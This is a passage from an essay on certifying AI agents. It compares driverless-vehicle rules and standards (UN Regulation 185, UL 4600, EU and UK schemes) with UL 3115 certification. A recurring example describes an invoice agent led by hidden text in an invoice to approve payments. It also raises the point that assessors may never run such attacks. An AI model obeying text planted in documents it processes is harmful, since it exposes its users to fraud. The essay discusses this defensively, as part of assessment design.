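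A model also differs from a camera because its behaviour changes whenever the agent builder rewrites its instructions. The model's developer can't list in advance which wordings its tests cover, so the builder has to test the model again inside the agent, even if every stated assumption holds.

Regulators are now considering a similar division for driverless cars. In October 2026, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency submitted a paper to a United Nations working group on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, they expect this to spare suppliers a new assessment for every type of vehicle. They also warn that requirements may be hard to split, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility may become unclear. They suggest, as one option, still validating the system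 in the actual vehicles. For agents, that would mean assessing the model once for what its developer can show, then assessing the finished agent in each use.

The deployer of the general office agent may be one person with a laptop. The builder might assume that this person reads every permission request, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. A private user cannot test such an assumption, so the builder would have to test it and bear the consequences if it is false.

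### What conformity to UL 4600 tells a buyer

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets stated requirements. A company can assess its own product, a customer can assess it before buying, or an outside body can assess it for everyone. Only an outside body's attestation counts as certification in the usual sense.

UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to work for the developer. According to Safe Autonomy, the developer doesn't have to reveal the safety case to the public or to any other company. The assessment report describes how fully the developer has met the standard's requirements but doesn't include the contents of the safety case.

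Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it withholds most of what a buyer needs. The standard lets the developer define acceptable risk, so a buyer such as a finance director could learn little from the reports without seeing the top claim, the acceptance criterion and the limits on use. A standard for agents could require developers to publish these three items while letting them keep the rest confidential.

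### How far vehicle regulators rely on safety cases

The United Nations forum adopted two versions of its driverless-vehicle rules in June 2026, because countries belong to two separate agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, and each country in it decides how much of the text to put into its own law.

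Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they have six months to object. The regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do, so late January 2027 is the earliest possible date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier estimate of about a month after adoption. Even if the regulation takes effect, vehicles will still need approval from national authorities to drive on public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

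The drafters chose to give arguments more weight than tests. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, cites the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits. Authorities examine the manufacturer's evidence and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

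Assessors therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer has to explain how it chose its test scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to show "reasonable coverage" of the ODD and its boundaries. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in presenting this requirement as demanding. The word "reasonable" still leaves much to the assessor's judgment. The invoice agent's developer could report that its tests covered every approved supplier and permitted page length, and an assessor would still have to notice that no test invoice contained hidden text.

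Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In September 2026, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no matching requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An implementation workshop first met on October 15, and GlobalAutoRegs lists draft guidance for the forum's November session, including a part on how to structure safety cases. If experienced vehicle authorities need this much help after about ten years of preparation, assessors of software agents will need at least as much.

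The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer presents a safety concept, which assessors examine and report on. This argument is necessary but not sufficient for approval. The regulation also requires physical tests and a certificate for the safety management system, and it includes a section on the competence of auditors and assessors.

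In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme that requires every self-driving vehicle to have a company answerable for how it drives. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the scheme fully in force in the second half of 2027. Having one answerable company would be useful for software agents too, because a customer who loses money shouldn't have to find out whether the model, the builder's program or the deployer's settings caused the loss before knowing whom to ask.

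American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that no federal regulation dealt specifically with automated driving, and that the United States would almost certainly not turn the UN text into law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would extend NHTSA's authority over such vehicles. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case, and it is accepting comments until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. American companies therefore still write safety cases mostly by choice at the federal level.

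### Turning UL 4600 into a regulation

U.S. law requires vehicle-safety standards to be specific and objective, so laboratories that test the same brakes should get the same result. Experts who read the same safety case, however, may well disagree. In May 2025, Koopman proposed in *Autonomous System Safety* to adapt UL 4600 into a regulatory standard by making it "objective and repeatable".

Repeatable checks have a clear appeal for regulators. If an assessor can reject a safety case merely because she finds it unconvincing, the manufacturer can't know in advance how to pass, and a lenient assessor can approve anything. A repeatable check would at least stop a manufacturer from leaving out a required topic. For an agent, such checks might include whether the builder has listed every tool the agent can use, set a payment limit and named the person who can shut the agent down.

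One objection is that the parts of a safety case that are easiest to check repeatably seldom fail. Assessors could all agree that the invoice agent's case included a trial on archived invoices and still miss the flaw that none of those invoices contained hidden text. A manufacturer that only has to pass the repeatable checks also has less reason to look for such flaws.

Another objection is that regulations become outdated. Safe Autonomy explained in 2021 that UL expected to update the standard every year or two and would allow a transition period after each update. A regulator that wrote one edition into law would have to amend the law to adopt the next. This matters less for vehicles than the expected schedule suggests, since UL has not replaced the 2023 edition, but it would matter a great deal for agents, whose builders keep discovering new kinds of attack.

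The objections are good reasons not to rely on repeatable checks alone, but a regulator could require those checks as a minimum and also have experts challenge the argument. The checks would be fairly cheap to enforce. The expert challenge would cost more and produce less consistent results, but it would be more likely to find the hidden text.

### UL 3115 and its first two certificates

On October 31, 2025, UL Solutions (2025) also published UL 3115, an "Outline of Investigation" for the safety of AI-based products in general. An outline of investigation is a set of criteria that the company develops for new technology with no established UL standard. The UL 3115 criteria include robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and security. A product that meets them may carry the UL Mark.

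UL 3115 applies to individual products. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how a whole organisation manages AI. A software firm could meet ISO/IEC 42001 by keeping good records and assigning clear duties, even if one of its agents paid forged invoices. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 adding similar organisational requirements to the UN vehicle rules, partly to avoid a new approval after every model update. That would save work, but the buyer's certificate would then cover only the supplier's procedures, not the updated model.

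The first two products received their certificates in March 2026 (UL Solutions, 2026). One is an "optimization agent" in Qcells' energy management system for data centres. It forecasts power generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site equipment and advises operators. The other is Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's cooling, fire-safety and other systems.

UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* describes how the Omniconn platform might work on a hot day. The platform detects that rooms facing the sun are warming faster than usual and recommends more cooling there, and staff approve, change or decline the recommendation. UL Solutions checked, among other things, whether operators could understand such recommendations and override the system. The announcement calls both products autonomous, but in this example the platform is closer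 to an adviser. The invoice agent would act with less supervision, since it schedules payments before anyone looks at them.

Assessors appear to have relied mainly on paperwork. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, the company's chief scientist says the service is currently all document review, with no physical testing. Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems. But the interview also describes testing how a system responds under different conditions, and the Omniconn case study mentions "targeted technical examination". Elsewhere, UL Solutions says the framework is designed to evaluate behaviour in real operating conditions. These statements may be consistent with document review if the assessors examine the maker's own test results. However, the March announcement's headline calls it an "AI Safety Testing Service", and a buyer could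 easily conclude that UL Solutions had run the products itself.

The difference would have determined the outcome of the invoice agent's assessment, because everything in the builder's documents was accurate. A reviewer who suspected a weakness could ask whether the builder had tested the agent with hidden text, but she couldn't put hidden text into an invoice herself and watch the agent approve it.

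| | UL 4600 | UL 3115 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Products that use AI, in any industry |
| Who writes it | UL, with a vote by a panel that includes outside experts | UL Solutions |
| Main demand | One safety case for everything that safety depends on | Evidence on topics such as robustness, data, transparency, oversight and security |
| Human supervisors | The standard leaves out how well they perform | Assessors examine whether people can oversee and override the product |
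| Assessment | Technical judgment by the development team and an independent audit | Document review by UL Solutions |
| Result | A report on the degree of conformity | A certificate and permission to use the UL Mark |

UL 3115's subject matter suits agents better than UL 4600's, because it covers software products and human oversight. UL 4600 is stricter about reasoning, because it requires a developer to connect every piece of evidence to a claim and defend the connection. UL Solutions' descriptions of UL 3115 list topics and evidence but don't mention an overall argument, so a developer could document its data, tests and human oversight separately without explaining why they are enough together. A standard for agents would need UL 3115's range of products, UL 4600's single argument and an assessor who runs attacks.

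There appears to be no public certificate for a general-purpose software agent under UL 4600, SOTIF (ISO 21448) or UL 3115. UL 4600 is for vehicles and SOTIF covers only road vehicles, so neither can be used to certify such an agent. UL 3115 has no such limit, but each certificate applies to one version of a product in one use at one time, so the builder of the general office agent would first have to choose a use.

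### Would a certificate inform buyers or reassure them?

Certification is useful first because most buyers can find out little about an agent themselves. A firm with 30 employees can't hire someone to attack an invoice agent before buying it, so without a certificate it has to trust the seller's claims. Certification can also change how the builder works. Omniconn reports that the evaluation made it write down practices its teams had followed informally, including who decides about AI risks and how operators learn about the system's limits. This is a customer's account on the assessor's website, but the effect is plausible, because an engineer who has to document a limit is more likely to notice that nobody has tested it.

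A certificate is more useful to buyers when the assessors reject more of the bad products. Suppose 100 firms each sell an invoice agent, and 60 of the agents meet the finance director's limit. Assessors who only read documents might pass 57 of the good agents and 20 of the 40 bad ones. A buyer who chose a certified agent at random would then get a good one 74% of the time, compared with 60% without certification. If the assessors also attacked each agent, and still passed 57 good ones but only four bad ones, the figure would rise to 93%.

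Even an accurate certificate can cause losses if it makes buyers less careful. If the invoice company sees a safety mark and gives the clerk other work, its yearly loss could rise from $75,000 to $500,000. The agent would still perform as certified, but the certification assumed that the clerk would stay in place.

In the interview, UL Solutions doesn't claim to declare AI safe in general, and it states that certification doesn't make a product free of risk or permanently approved. But a mark on a product carries none of these qualifications. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules for vehicles but similarly warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

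A certificate is also only as good as the assessor's competence. The invoice agent's assessor needs to understand safety arguments, attacks on language models and bookkeeping, and few people know all three. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the UN regulation's competence requirements for vehicle approval authorities would also apply to those that accept another country's approval. Britain answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. This is efficient, but every country that recognises an approval depends on the competence of the country that granted it. If companies accepted each other's agent certificates, builders could look for the least demanding assessor.

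The agent builder may be willing to show the assessor everything it has, while the model developer refuses, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data or failed tests. Even greater access might not be enough, because nobody can read a language model line by line. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised this concern about driving systems that use a single AI model from camera to steering, since investigators may be unable to find out why such a system crashed. The invoice agent's assessor can avoid much of the problem by working on a copy of the whole agent and checking the payment controls outside the model. She can then support a claim about what the agent can pay without understanding how the model reads an invoice.

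Independence is harder to secure, because the builder normally pays the assessor and can take its business elsewhere after a bad result. UL Solutions wrote the criteria for UL 3115, sells assessments against them and also sells advice and training on AI safety. Nothing suggests that it has misused this position, but it is stricter with certain medical-device customers. It states on its website that it can't provide consultancy to them, to avoid conflicts of interest. A standard for agents could similarly bar an assessor from certifying a product that it had helped to design. It could also have a regulator or an insurer choose the assessor, so that a builder couldn't reward leniency with more work.

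A certificate's wording can prevent some false reassurance. The invoice agent's certificate could name the exact version of the agent and its model, the $5,000 limit, the approved supplier list and the date. It could report an error rate below one in 1,000 on ordinary mail and the number of invoices behind that figure. It could state beside this, in the same size of type, that the result depends on a clerk reviewing every payment and that the assessor can't estimate how often a determined fraudster would succeed. It should also show whether the assessor attacked the agent or only read about it. A finance director could then compare two such certificates and would know that she needs to keep a clerk on payment review.

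Under those conditions, premise 8 holds for the invoice agent if the assessor is competent, has a working copy to attack and doesn't depend on the builder for future business. An assessor could certify that the general office agent can't transfer money or delete backups, and a buyer could rely on that. But the buyer wants to know whether the agent will do its next job properly, whatever that job is, and the assessor has no evidence about that.
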